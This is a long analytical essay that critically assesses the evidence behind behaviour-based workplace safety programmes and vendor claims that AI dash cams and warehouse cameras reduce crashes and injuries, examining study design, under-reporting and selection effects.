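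Chance affects yearly injury counts proportionally more at small sites. At the 1992 American rate, a site with 1,000 workers would average 89 injuries a year, and chance would typically move that count by about nine, or 11%, in either direction. A site with 50 workers would average four or five, and chance would typically move the count by two, or nearly half. The studies that Tuncel and colleagues found ranged in size from 10 to 1,000 people.

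Regression to the mean could easily produce a fall of a third at a small plant. It is a much less convincing explanation for a fall of 87%, unless the plant had very few injuries to begin with. Readers of a before-and-after study need to know why the programme started when it did and how many earlier years the baseline covers. A comparison site that had an equally bad year would help even more, since regression to the mean should lower its injuries too.

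### Krause's 73 sites

Supporters of the method could most reasonably cite a study that Tom Krause, the consultant who argues that good programmes also find hazards, published with colleagues in 1999. It followed 73 sites for up to five years. According to Krause's summary in *Moving to the 2nd Generation in Behavior-Based Safety* (2001), injuries were on average 26% below the baseline in the first year and 69% below it by the fifth.

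Krause was co-founder and chief executive of Behavioral Science Technology, a consultancy that sells the method, and the sites were its clients. The people who chose the sites and analysed the data therefore had a financial interest in a good result, though this doesn't make the figures false.

The study was better designed than a single before-and-after comparison because its sites started the programme at different times. Krause argues that this shows the programme reduced injuries. If injuries at each site fell after its own starting date, a change in the law or the economy is an unlikely cause, because it would have affected all the sites at about the same time. But staggered starts don't rule out regression to the mean or under-reporting. Each site may have started the programme in response to a bad year, and workers might have begun to hide injuries when it started.

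Krause also says the results were equally good at sites with high and low injury rates. This is some evidence against regression to the mean as the explanation, since it should produce bigger falls where injuries had been unusually frequent. It is not conclusive, because a plant with a low rate for its industry can still start a programme after a year that was bad by its own standards.

The continuing improvement is more impressive, because regression to the mean would normally produce one drop and then a plateau, whereas these sites seemed to keep improving for five years. The general decline in American injuries was also much smaller than 69%.

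Drop-outs could explain part of the rise from 26% to 69%, because some sites had less than five years of data and the 69% therefore describes a smaller group. Suppose ten sites start a programme, and in the first year five of them cut injuries by 70% while the other five see no change. The average fall is 35%. If the five sites that saw no change then drop the programme and stop sending data, the average rises to 70% even though no site has improved further.

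A lot else can change at a factory in five years. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), who wrote a standard text on research design, warn that the longer a treatment takes to show an effect, the more rival explanations there are. The same reasoning applies to an effect that keeps growing. By the fifth year, a site may have replaced its most dangerous machines, which would also lower its injury rate.

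So the first-year figure of 26% is open to doubt because of regression to the mean, and the fifth-year figure because of drop-outs and other changes. It would be surprising if all 73 sites had achieved nothing. But an employer can't tell from the study how much of the fall to expect from observation and feedback.

### What the wider reviews add

Several teams have since analysed the existing reviews. *Effective Components of Behavioural Interventions Aiming to Reduce Injury within the Workplace* (Bowdler and colleagues, 2023) covers 19 reviews of attempts to change safety behaviour in high-risk industries. Eleven found some evidence of fewer injuries or accidents, seven found effects on outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, and one found no effect of any kind.

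Eleven out of 19 is less encouraging than it sounds, because ten of the 19 reviews included a warning that their evidence was weak in quality or quantity. The reviews also covered much more than behaviour-based safety, including hearing protection and preventing needle injuries.

Bowdler and colleagues rated 12 of the reviews as good, including the one by Tuncel and colleagues. That rating reflects how carefully the reviewers did their work, and even a careful review cannot make up for poor studies.

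Two of the seven reviews found that the programmes had changed people's behaviour but found no effect on injury rates. There may have been too few injuries to detect a difference, or the behaviours that changed may have had little to do with injuries. Either way, a fall in unsafe acts was not enough to show that fewer people got hurt.

Construction is a severe test of behaviour-based safety because it has the highest injury rate of the major industries. *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers*, from Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, included only studies with a control group or repeated measurements over time. It found 17 such studies up to April 2017. None tested peer feedback, a central part of behaviour-based safety, on its own.

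Cochrane rated all the evidence as very low quality. Its main concern was that other changes at the same time could have caused the results. Safety training produced no clear reduction in injuries in two studies. A safety campaign with several components was followed by a lasting fall in injuries at one company, but no such fall followed a similar approach across a region. The reviewers added that nobody had adequately evaluated the vast majority of the safety measures that textbooks and consultants recommend. The lack of good trials is therefore not unique to behaviour-based safety.

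*Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a broader survey that RAND Europe researchers wrote for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, reached a similar view of the field. It covers 53 reviews published from 2015 onwards. Most of the reviews that assessed the quality of their studies found it poor or moderate. The report says behavioural, leadership and safety-culture approaches had "some success", citing two reviews. It concludes that the evidence supports particular measures in particular settings but no general rule for all industries.

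Many of the underlying studies did not count injuries. In one review of safety training, only three of 90 evaluations measured accident or injury rates, and in a review of the dairy industry, none of 16 did. The evaluations more often measured what workers knew or felt about safety. Studies also rarely tested why a programme should work. In one review, five of 15 programmes had a stated theory behind them, and evaluators measured the parts of only one before and after.

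Lloyd's Register Foundation also reports that several reviewers thought small samples and weak study designs had exaggerated the effects. This is a reason to expect smaller reductions in injuries than the published ones, though it doesn't show how much smaller.

### Which parts of a programme matter

Of the 19 reviews that Bowdler and colleagues examined, ten concluded that programmes with several components work better than those with one, and five favoured tailoring a programme to its workers. The count of ten is a little odd, because it includes a review of construction that their paper lists as finding no effect.

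When a programme has several components, it is also difficult to tell which ones reduced injuries. For example, a company might train its workers, have them observe each other, repair the stairs and replace a plant manager before injuries fall. Dyreborg and colleagues found in their Campbell review that combinations of measures tended to work better when they included an engineering control, so repairing the stairs may account for much of the improvement.

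Krause's own data give some support to this. His firm sorted the reasons that workers gave observers for 13,264 at-risk behaviours. Most of the reasons were problems with facilities and equipment or failures to recognise a hazard. Krause also separates safe acts that a worker can freely choose from those that are difficult or impossible. Holding an installed handrail is a free choice, using a ladder may be difficult if it is kept far away, and holding a handrail that nobody has installed is impossible. At many sites, the difficult and impossible cases were more common than the free choices.

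If that is typical, a programme may reduce injuries mainly because observers discover obstacles and managers remove them. An employer who copies the observation and coaching, using checklists or cameras, but does not remove the obstacles would then get much less benefit.

There is less evidence on who should run a programme. Cooper's *Behavioral safety interventions* describes an early form, popular from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, in which supervisors observed workers and rewarded safe behaviour. The behaviour did not last once the rewards stopped. Later programmes put workers in charge but often left managers out. Krause describes the same mistake and says companies learned that a programme lasts only if both managers and workers are involved.

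Management support has been discussed more than it has been tested. *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance* cites research in which injury rates fell by 50 to 75% within a fairly short time, but notes that reviewers and commentators were still calling for studies of what keeps a programme going.

*Critical Success Factors for Behavior-Based Safety* (1999) compared programmes at 20 organisations, eight that required workers to take part and 12 that let them choose. Workers in the compulsory programmes reported more involvement, more trust in managers and colleagues, and more frequent positive feedback. These results do not establish that employers should make participation compulsory. Managers who were already committed to safety may have been more willing to require it, and the results are based on what workers said about the programmes rather than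 on injury numbers.

Krause later stopped using the name "behaviour-based safety". Safety+Health's *Consultant changes tune on behavior-based safety* attributes the change partly to union opposition and partly to his gradual realisation that safety depends on leadership and culture.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

The most damaging objection to this record, raised by unions, is that the programmes may have reduced the reporting of injuries rather than the injuries themselves. Evaluators usually count injuries from the employer's log, which includes an injury only if somebody reports it.

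Suppose a plant has 20 recordable injuries a year, four serious and 16 minor. A worker can't easily hide a broken leg, but can dress a cut and see a doctor privately. If workers begin to hide half of the minor injuries, the log will list 12 injuries instead of 20, a fall of 40%. Nobody is any safer, and some workers may get worse treatment because they are pretending the injury happened at home.

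Prizes are the most obvious reason to hide an injury. Jessie Godbey, who taught occupational safety at Jacksonville State University, told Greene that most workers probably wouldn't hide an injury for a coffee cup, but that a larger prize is tempting.

Team bonuses add pressure from colleagues. Suppose each member of a 20-person crew will get $100 if nobody reports an injury before the end of the year. In December, one of them sprains a wrist. Reporting it would cost that worker $100 and the other 19 a total of $1,900, and they would all know whose fault it was. Even a worker who doesn't care about the money may not report the injury, to avoid losing the bonus for everyone else.

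Fear of blame can discourage workers from reporting injuries even when no prize is offered. If an employer responds to each injury by looking for something careless the worker did, workers will learn that reporting an injury invites trouble. Discipline for an unsafe act has a different effect from discipline after an injury. Warning everyone seen without goggles gives workers a reason to wear them, but if a supervisor checks for missing goggles only when someone has an eye injury, workers have a reason to conceal the injury.

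Some of these pressures can be unintended. Union officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, about workplaces where injured workers had to wear an orange vest. Several experts told the GAO that drug testing after every reported injury can discourage workers from reporting injuries, more so than routine testing of everyone.

The GAO began its report with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. An employer can therefore reward workers for low injury rates while they are afraid to report hazards that could kill them, though this case doesn't prove that the refinery's injury figures were false or that the bonuses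 contributed to the explosion.

### What the studies of incentives found

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) divides reward schemes into two types. Rate-based schemes reward workers for low numbers of reported injuries, for example with $100 for a year without one. Behaviour-based schemes reward acts such as pointing out a hazard. The term "behaviour-based" is confusing here because the GAO uses it for a type of reward, not a full programme of checklists, observation and feedback.

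The GAO surveyed a representative sample of American manufacturing sites with at least 11 employees and estimated how common these practices were in 2010:

| Practice | Share of manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Rewards for low injury rates | 22% |
| Rewards for safe behaviour or suggestions | 14% |
| Discipline for unsafe behaviour | 69% |
| Drug and alcohol tests after incidents | 56% |

About 25% had at least one of the two types of reward. Discipline was therefore much more common than rewards, and investigators who ask only about rewards when studying under-reporting would miss most of the workplaces where people may have a reason not to report injuries.

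Evidence that rewards suppress injury reports was scarce. The GAO searched for American studies published between January 2001 and October 2011 and found six that evaluated incentive schemes. Only two examined whether the schemes affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect.

Brown, Trinkoff and colleagues (2005) surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and found no difference linked to rewards for low injury rates. Lauver and Lester (2007) asked workers about reported and unreported injuries and near misses, and found no effect from rewards for safe behaviour. Both studies relied on what workers remembered or believed, so the GAO did not treat either as definitive. Lauver and Lester's study also didn't examine injury-free bonuses, so it doesn't address concerns about them.

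Hinze (2002) indirectly tested whether rewarding low injury rates leads workers to hide injuries. He found lower recorded injury rates where employers rewarded safe behaviour, but no effect where they rewarded low rates. If rewards for low rates had led many workers to hide injuries, recorded rates should have fallen. Perhaps few workers hid injuries, but companies with more injuries may also have been the most likely to introduce a bonus, which would mask any fall in recorded rates.

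Morantz and Mas (2008) studied drug testing after accidents at a large retail chain and found evidence that it discouraged workers from reporting relatively minor injuries that were easy to hide. This is what we would expect if workers weigh the trouble of reporting against their need for treatment. The study covered one kind of policy at one company, so it can't show how much under-reporting a behaviour-based safety programme causes.

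One of the better results in construction comes from a study, reviewed by Cochrane, of a company-level drug-free workplace programme. Injuries fell by 7.6 per 100 workers a year in the first year. If the programme tested people after injuries, part of that fall may have come from workers reporting fewer minor injuries.

The GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought rewards for low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially when the injury was minor and the reward was large. Some said researchers had trouble measuring this effect because, without access to medical records, they can't identify people who were hurt but never reported it. Comparing the employer's log with clinic or insurance records can uncover some of these cases, but few evaluations of behaviour-based safety have made this comparison.

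Under-reporting is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the published declines in recorded injuries, and some evidence supports it, but these studies don't show that it explains most of them. Critics who treat every decline as concealment claim more than anyone has measured. So do consultants who present a decline in recorded injuries as a decline in actual injuries without checking what workers stood to lose by reporting.

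The recorded injury rate can also make a programme look worse than it is. The GAO found four studies of how a workplace's general approach to safety affects reporting. In three of them, two of which shared an author, a good safety culture made workers more likely to report injuries. A programme that makes workers less afraid to report could therefore raise the recorded rate for a while even as real injuries fall, and an employer who judged it only by the injury log might cancel it.

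### Programmes without injury-free prizes

Many supporters of behaviour-based safety accept the criticism of prizes but say their programmes don't use them. Krause prefers feedback to raffle tickets and other tangible rewards. He argues that workers who improve because of feedback do so because they value good performance, whereas workers offered a prize learn to want the prize. He objects to companies that use the label "behaviour-based safety" for schemes that pay people for having no injuries.

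The American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), draws a similar line. Its examples of better incentives, listed in Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), include T-shirts for members of safety committees, modest rewards for safety suggestions, and a party when the whole company completes its training. Workers can earn all of these even in a year when they report an injury. By 2012, OSHA had barred employers with rewards based on injury rates from a scheme that exempts model employers from routine inspections.

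Removing the prize gives workers one less reason to stay silent about injuries, and probably makes the injury log a fairer measure of the programme. But a reward for safe behaviour can distort the behaviour data, which may then be less accurate than the injury log. If observers win something for submitting 20 checklists a month, some will fill them in at their desks. Friendly observers will also tick "safe" if the crew wins something for a high percentage of safe acts.

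Even when a programme offers no prizes, people in the workplace can have other reasons to hide injuries. According to GAO, most American manufacturers had more than one of the four practices it asked about. The letter carriers' agreement in Morgantown was unusual in dealing directly with discipline. An observer may promise a worker that nobody will be punished, while the company's separate disciplinary policy lets a supervisor give a warning after the next injury. Managers' bonuses may also depend on the injury rate, and managers have more control than shop-floor workers over what goes into the log.

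The reply has a different weakness. Krause says that companies often adopt the method because it is fashionable, commit too few resources, fail, and then conclude that it doesn't work. This surely happens, but if every failure shows that the company wasn't doing real behaviour-based safety, no result could count against the method, and an employer can't know beforehand whether its own programme will count as real. A consultant who makes this argument should be willing to say before the programme starts what would count as doing it properly, and then to publish the injury figures for every client who did.

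## Judging claims that cameras reduce injuries

Vendors of AI safety monitoring advertise reductions of more than 70% in crashes and injuries. The best independent evidence is more modest and comes from trials in vehicles, where drivers took fewer risks when supervisors reviewed video clips with them. But these trials measured risky driving, and counted too few crashes, or none, to show whether the monitoring prevented injuries.

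### Coaching and warning lights in 315 vehicles

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes the most informative trial, which the American research institute NIOSH ran from April 2012 to July 2014. It covered 315 vehicles and 625 drivers at 20 sites across two companies. One company's technicians drove pickup trucks to oil and gas operations, and the other's drivers delivered goods to convenience stores.

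Every vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. The system saved 30 seconds of video whenever it detected hard braking, a swerve or a similar jolt. A small light near the mirror could flash yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Supervisors aimed to hold a private coaching session each week with any driver who had a serious clip, where they would watch it together.

The sites formed three groups, including a control group that got neither lights nor coaching at any point. After a baseline period without individual feedback, one of the other two groups got lights alone while the other got lights and coaching. These two groups then swapped, and in a final period neither got feedback. This crossover design shows how the same group responds to each kind of feedback.

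Bell and colleagues looked at the share of clips that showed severe risky driving, such as texting or several lesser faults at once:

| Period | Groups given feedback | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights alone | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The lights-alone figure is for the group that had not yet had coaching, and the control group's 9.8% covers both middle periods.

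Risky driving fell in the control group too, but it fell further with coaching and lights (odds ratio 0.52, 95% interval 0.33–0.82). With lights alone the ratio was 0.86, with an interval of 0.51 to 1.43. That range includes both a halving of the odds and a 43% rise, so the trial doesn't settle whether lights alone work. *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, NIOSH's summary for employers, reports "no decline" with in-vehicle feedback alone. That is too strong, because risky driving did decline in that group, though not clearly more than in the control group.

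The lights were also cruder than the alerts vendors now sell. They made no sound and flashed only after a harsh manoeuvre, whereas a current camera can detect a phone in the driver's hand and prompt the driver to put it down.

Seat belts matter here because they reduce injuries even when they don't prevent a crash. During coaching, the share of clips showing someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% in the coached group. The odds ratio against the control group was 0.18, but much of that difference arose because the control group's share rose from 31% to 40%. After the feedback ended, the groups no longer differed clearly. The improvement in severe risky driving lasted through a follow-up of about three months.

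These results are better than we would expect from the Campbell review, which found that individual coaching has little or no effect. One likely reason is that the review looked at injuries, while Bell and colleagues looked at behaviour. Video may also make coaching more effective, because a driver can't easily dispute a clip of himself rolling through a stop sign.

### What the NIOSH trial left out

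The vendor would not score clips of collisions because it worried about liability, so Bell and colleagues left them out of the analysis. If a driver texted and then hit another car, the clip of the crash would not have counted as risky driving. The trial can't show whether coaching prevented crashes, and NIOSH itself acknowledges limited evidence on which features of these systems prevent them.

The vendor also supplied the equipment, trained the supervisors and coded all the other clips. NIOSH researchers reasonably did not code the video, to protect the drivers' privacy, but this meant that the company selling the system decided which clips showed dangerous driving.

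The team discarded another 16% of the clips because something obstructed the view or the camera had shifted. This could have biased the results in either direction. If coached drivers were more likely than others to nudge the camera aside, for instance, coaching would look more effective than it was.

Drivers could also learn to brake and turn gently, which the vendor called learning to "drive softer", and so keep using a phone without triggering the camera to save a clip. For its ordinary customers, the vendor adjusted the trigger from time to time so that clips kept coming in. For the trial, it kept a second, more sensitive trigger fixed and picked one clip per vehicle per day at random. Bell and colleagues measured the share of clips with risky driving, so a driver would not appear safer just by producing fewer clips. The study could still have missed people who texted while driving smoothly.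 An employer who counts events on a dashboard has none of these protections and may not know that the vendor has changed the trigger.

All the vehicles had cameras, including those in the control group, and every site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' collective record. The trial therefore tests the effect of individual feedback, and can't show what installing cameras does by itself. The shared graph probably reduced the difference between the groups. Bell and colleagues assigned the 13 oil and gas sites to groups at random, but not the seven delivery sites, so the groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

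The published odds ratios also look too favourable beside the trial's own clip counts. During coaching, the odds of severe risky driving fell to 0.544 of their baseline level, while in the control group they fell to 0.757 of theirs:

0.544 ÷ 0.757 ≈ 0.72

The raw counts imply that coaching cut the odds of risky driving by 28% relative to the control group (an odds ratio of 0.72), while the published ratio of 0.52 implies a cut of 48%. For the period after feedback ended, the raw counts give a ratio of 0.51, and the published figure is 0.27. The statistical model allowed for repeated clips from the same vehicle, which could explain some of the gap. But both published ratios are close to the square of the raw ones, as they would be if the analysis had added together the changes in the two feedback groups instead of averaging them. Only someone with the original analysis could confirm this.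 Coaching would still have reduced risky driving relative to the control group, but by much less than published, so an employer should not count on it to halve risky driving.

### From seven collisions to 801 lives

Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi carried out an earlier trial for the American truck safety regulator, reported in *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations*. Hickman and Hanowski published on it again in 2011. Two trucking companies each installed DriveCam, a video system, in 50 trucks. The cameras recorded for four weeks without feedback, and then drivers had 13 weeks of warning lights and coaching. Recorded events fell by 37% at one company, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52% at the other, from 4.0 to 1.9.

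This evidence is weaker than the NIOSH trial's. The study had no control group, and 23 of the 100 drivers left or had faulty recorders. The statistical tests also allowed only for a change in the hoped-for direction. Under the more usual test, which allows for a rise or a fall, chance would produce differences this large about 10% of the time at the first company and 7% at the second, so neither result would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

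Unlike the NIOSH team, Hickman and colleagues reported collisions, but there were only seven. Three happened in 454,000 miles before feedback and four in 1.79 million miles with it. The collision rate fell by about two-thirds, but if feedback made no difference, a drop at least this large would still occur by chance roughly 15% of the time.

Lytx, which sells DriveCam, commissioned Hickman to apply the results of this small trial to national crash data. *Study Says Video-Based Safety System Could Cut Fatalities 20%* (Lockridge, 2014) reports the conclusion that DriveCam could save 801 lives and prevent about 39,000 injuries a year if every commercial vehicle over 10,000 pounds had it. An association of drivers who own their trucks called the methodology faulty.

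The calculation works only if crashes fall in proportion to risky events, and seven collisions are too few to show that they do. Hickman also cautioned that it assumed every company would follow the coaching programme properly. In the NIOSH trial, where supervisors had training and researchers were watching the results, one site coached only 52% of the drivers due at least one session.

Fleets with fewer harsh driving events, meaning hard braking, acceleration or turning, don't always have fewer crashes. Samsara, an American company that sells vehicle cameras and fleet software, has compared its customers by industry. Mining, oil and gas fleets had 8% fewer harsh events than average but 106% more crashes. The roads and vehicles in these industries are unusual, so harsh events may still predict crashes within a single fleet, but somebody has to check this before treating a drop in events as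 a drop in injuries.

### The electronic logging mandate

Monitoring can reduce one risky behaviour while increasing others that are not monitored. This is usually called displacement. The best example in transport involves electronic logs rather than cameras.

On 18 December 2017, the United States began requiring nearly all long-haul trucks to carry a device that records the driver's working hours. Paper logbooks had been easy to falsify. The government had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue. But the rule did not change how drivers were paid, and most of those working for hire still earned more by covering more miles.

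Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the mandate using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier were the control group. According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall, and may have risen.

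The likely explanation is that drivers speed up to earn the same money in fewer hours. A driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours averaged 50 miles an hour. If the device now makes that driver stop after 11 hours, they have to average almost 55 to earn the same money.

The raw figures fit this explanation. The same three researchers report in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (MH&L News) that weekly unsafe-driving violations rose by 43% among owner-operators, 19% among carriers with two to six trucks, and 6.5% among large carriers, which the mandate hardly affected. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and fell slightly among large carriers. The researchers' conclusion did not change when they allowed for freight volumes and new registrations, in case the economy had put more small carriers on the road.

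*Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (2019), an early version of the study, seems to be the version that Steve Bryan, chief executive of the trucking data firm Vigillo, objected to. Bryan told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He had compared the eight months before and after strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. He did not dispute the finding on crashes.

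Both could be right, because speeding is only one kind of unsafe driving and an industry-wide total can fall while owner-operators get worse. Bryan's earlier period included more than three months when the mandate was already in force, and he compared different seasons. He had no control group, so I would give more weight to Scott and colleagues on small carriers.

Bryan thought drivers slowed down because many of the new devices also reported their speed to the office. Owner-operators have no safety manager to notice those reports. If he is right, employers can reduce speeding by monitoring drivers' speed when somebody will act on the data, but monitoring only their hours may push drivers towards speeding.

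AI cameras watch for more kinds of behaviour than a logging device does, so workers have fewer unmonitored ways to take risks. But the cameras don't remove the reason for taking risks. If drivers can meet a delivery schedule only by speeding and the cameras stop the speeding, drivers may save time by unloading carelessly or skipping vehicle checks. An evaluation should therefore measure both crashes and some risks that the cameras don't cover.

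### Samsara's 73% fall in crashes

In November 2025, Samsara published a study of more than 2,600 fleets with at least 175 vehicles each. Among those that used its full package of road- and driver-facing cameras, in-cab alerts, and coaching, the crash rate was 73% lower in their thirtieth month as customers than in their first. Kelly Soderlund, the company's head of insights, rounded this up to "nearly 75%" in the headline (Soderlund 2025, *Samsara Safety Report*).

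All the fleets were Samsara customers, so the study has no comparison with fleets that didn't buy the system. It also has no crash rate from before the purchase, because the baseline is each customer's first full month on the platform. Samsara doesn't say how many fleets the 73% is based on. The 2,600 fleets include some that did not use the full package, and for all fleets of this size the fall was 37%.

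The dates reveal a bigger problem. Samsara says it tracked outcomes from January 2023 to June 2025, which is exactly 30 months. A fleet that joined in 2024 could not have reached its thirtieth month by then, while a fleet whose first month was in mid-2022 had it before tracking started. Only fleets whose first full month was January 2023 could supply both figures. Unless Samsara used data from outside its stated period, it was mostly comparing the first month of newer customers with the thirtieth month of older ones. (The stated sample also includes purchases up to 31 December 2025, six weeks after the study came out, so the description of the method may just be careless.)

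This matters because crash rates differ greatly between industries. In Samsara's data, transport and warehousing fleets had 31% fewer crashes per mile than average, while mining, oil and gas fleets had 106% more. If these two kinds of fleet each drove half the miles in the first-month group, but transport drove 90% of the miles in the thirtieth-month group, the overall crash rate would be 40% lower:

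- First month: 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 2.06 ≈ 1.38
- Thirtieth month: 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 2.06 ≈ 0.83

No fleet in this example became safer. The real mix of customers may have changed less than this, or in the opposite direction, but monthly averages can't distinguish a change in the mix from a change in safety. Samsara could distinguish them by publishing results for only the fleets it followed from start to finish.

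Drop-outs could also flatter the later months, as with Krause's 73 sites, if customers with disappointing results gave up on the cameras.

Fleets that use the full package probably differ from the others in ways that affect crashes. To coach drivers regularly, an employer has to want a safety programme and have the staff to run it. In Menzies' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*, Soderlund says that larger fleets tend to have more resources and are better at enforcement. She was explaining why they got the best results from the cameras, but the same qualities could reduce crashes without any cameras, so the gap between 73% and 37% may partly reflect better management.

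Samsara also reports changes in its customers' official safety scores, which American regulators compile from inspections, crash reports and investigations. These do include a period before the purchase. Unsafe-driving scores improved by 43%, but only among what the company calls "improving customers". Leaving out the customers who got worse would guarantee an improvement for any product. The score for drugs and alcohol improved by 83% on the same basis. A dash camera has no obvious way to reduce drug use that much, which suggests that selecting customers this way produces large improvements by itself. Menzies' article repeats the percentages as results for fleets using AI, without mentioning that they cover only "improving" customers.

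Samsara also calculated a correlation of −0.85 between crash rates and months on its platform, and acknowledged that this shows association, not causation. Any two things that change steadily over time will have a strong correlation. If a fleet's crash rate fell for 30 months because it was replacing old trucks with ones that brake automatically, the correlation with months on Samsara would be just as strong.

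An older claim from the same company suggests how much these figures depend on which fleets are sampled. According to FleetOwner's *Samsara reports customer crashes down, fuel efficiency, and utilization up* (2022), almost 400 fleets had reduced accidents by 47% in their first 12 months. In the 2025 study, with more than six times as many fleets, the overall fall was 37% after 30 months. The samples and definitions may differ, but an employer who had budgeted for a 47% reduction would probably have seen a smaller one.

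Some of Samsara's customers quite likely did become safer. The NIOSH trial is good evidence that coaching with video reduces risky driving, and phone use fell by 96% in Samsara's data, which would be hard to explain entirely by a change of customers. But speeding fell by only 4% in the first six months. The crash figures don't show how much of the 73% fall came from the cameras, so an employer should not use that percentage to calculate how soon the system will pay for itself.

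### Newer studies of vehicle cameras

A study now under way could provide better evidence on crashes. In June 2026 the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's non-profit research organisation, invited trucking companies to send in data on driver-facing cameras by 24 July (ATRI, 2026). It does not appear to have published results by early December.

ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) asks each company for figures from the last full year before it installed any driver-facing cameras and from a year in which at least 98% of its trucks had them. The figures include miles driven and crashes that killed or injured someone or required a tow truck. This avoids two of the weaknesses in Samsara's study, because the same companies supply both sets of figures and the baseline predates the cameras.

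ATRI also asks when each company introduced other technology, such as automatic braking, and whether it uses the footage for coaching or discipline. If enough companies respond, the researchers could see whether crashes fell more where managers used the footage for coaching. They plan a separate survey of companies without driver-facing cameras, which could serve as a comparison group if the survey covers the same years.

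The companies are volunteers, however, and those with good results have more reason to take part. The main survey is only for companies that have fully deployed the cameras, so it will miss any that tried them on a few trucks and gave up. Some may have bought cameras after an unusually bad year, in which case regression to the mean would make the cameras look more effective than they are. ATRI announced that the study will assess how cameras "can positively impact safety", which is not neutral wording.

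Random assignment would deal with most of these problems, and it is feasible with drivers. For a trial of smartphone feedback, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) recruited ordinary motorists, recorded their driving for six weeks, then randomly assigned them to four groups for the next 12 weeks. In the control group, the app only monitored their driving. Fleet drivers differ from these motorists because their employer sees the results, but a fleet could use the same basic design.

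Other recent work tests whether the cameras detect what they should. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025), by Virginia Tech researchers, compared how well devices from Motive, Samsara and Lytx captured unsafe behaviour and alerted the driver, and surveyed 188 commercial drivers about them. An earlier test, *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing*, used only one driver, and its limitations section states that it did not assess crash prevention. Good detection is necessary, since a camera can do little about unsafe behaviour it misses. But detection results don't show that a camera prevents crashes, though vendors sometimes cite them as if they did.

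The most encouraging newer result on alerts comes from a study of more than 228,000 vehicle visits to 4,080 Californian roadwork zones, described by TREDS, a driving-safety programme at the University of California San Diego. Commercial drivers who got an in-cab alert as they approached a zone slowed down significantly more than a control group without alerts. Such an alert warns drivers of a specific hazard while they still have time to react, whereas the NIOSH lights signalled a manoeuvre they had already made. The alerts also don't need a camera pointed at the driver.

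### Fatigue cameras

A fatigue camera monitors the driver's eyes and face, and sounds an alarm if the eyes stay closed too long. The older vehicle trials provide little evidence about whether this works, because their cameras saved a clip only when the vehicle jolted, and a driver could doze on a straight road without producing one. Fatigue made up under 5% of the behaviours that coders recorded in the NIOSH clips, and that category included yawning.

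Vendors tend to offer customer stories instead. Samsara's is about DHL, a logistics company that runs many of its vehicles overnight. DHL uses drowsiness alerts to get tired drivers off the road, and Samsara credits this with a 26% reduction in accidents. But DHL also introduced lane-departure warnings and driver safety scores, and Samsara gives no comparison with similar drivers who didn't have the cameras, so the reduction may have had nothing to do with fatigue.

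Fewer alarms would not be enough to show success either. An alarm may wake a driver who then carries on for another three hours, just as tired, and the event log would look the same as if the driver had stopped to sleep. An evaluation needs to record what happened after each alarm, including whether the driver took a break and whether anyone changed the next night's shift. It also needs to compare the monitored drivers' crashes with those of similar drivers without fatigue cameras.

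The potential benefit also depends on how many crashes fatigue causes. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited and much weaker than the link with unsafe driving. That may be one reason the logging mandate disappointed. A mine or a night-delivery fleet could have a much bigger fatigue problem than the average trucking company, and should check its own crash records before deciding.

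### Voxel's 77% fall in injuries

Much of the evidence that employers see for cameras in warehouses and factories comes from vendors' customer stories. A striking example is Voxel's *Americold Saved $1.1M Annually and Reduced Injures By 77%*. Voxel sells software that analyses video from a site's existing security cameras, and Americold runs more than 200 cold-storage warehouses.

The 77% comes from one of those warehouses, according to Voxel's advice on cold storage. Voxel doesn't explain how it chose the site, and a company with many customers can nearly always find one warehouse where injuries have fallen sharply. Voxel's *How to Reduce Warehouse Injuries* restates the figure as reductions of "up to 77%", a best case from which an employer can't work out the typical reduction.

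The customer story doesn't say how many injuries there were. If the 77% refers to a simple count, the smallest possible numbers are 13 injuries before and three after. Chance would rarely cause a fall that big from an ordinary year. But Americold had above-average injury rates at several sites, and a former manager recalls headquarters calling every month to complain that incidents were "going through the roof". Injuries tend to fall from a baseline like that even without cameras.

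Lost working days fell from 288 to zero. A few people with long absences could account for all 288 days, so the drop may add little evidence beyond the injury figure.

Besides using the cameras, the warehouse also rewarded workers whom the video showed working safely, replaced discipline for bad lifting with friendlier coaching, and changed its safety training. These changes and the video may each have helped, but Voxel can't separate their effects. The manager also says that productivity had risen by 20% while the injuries were happening, and that he didn't get the same gains the next year. If the warehouse stopped pushing for more speed, that alone could have prevented some injuries.

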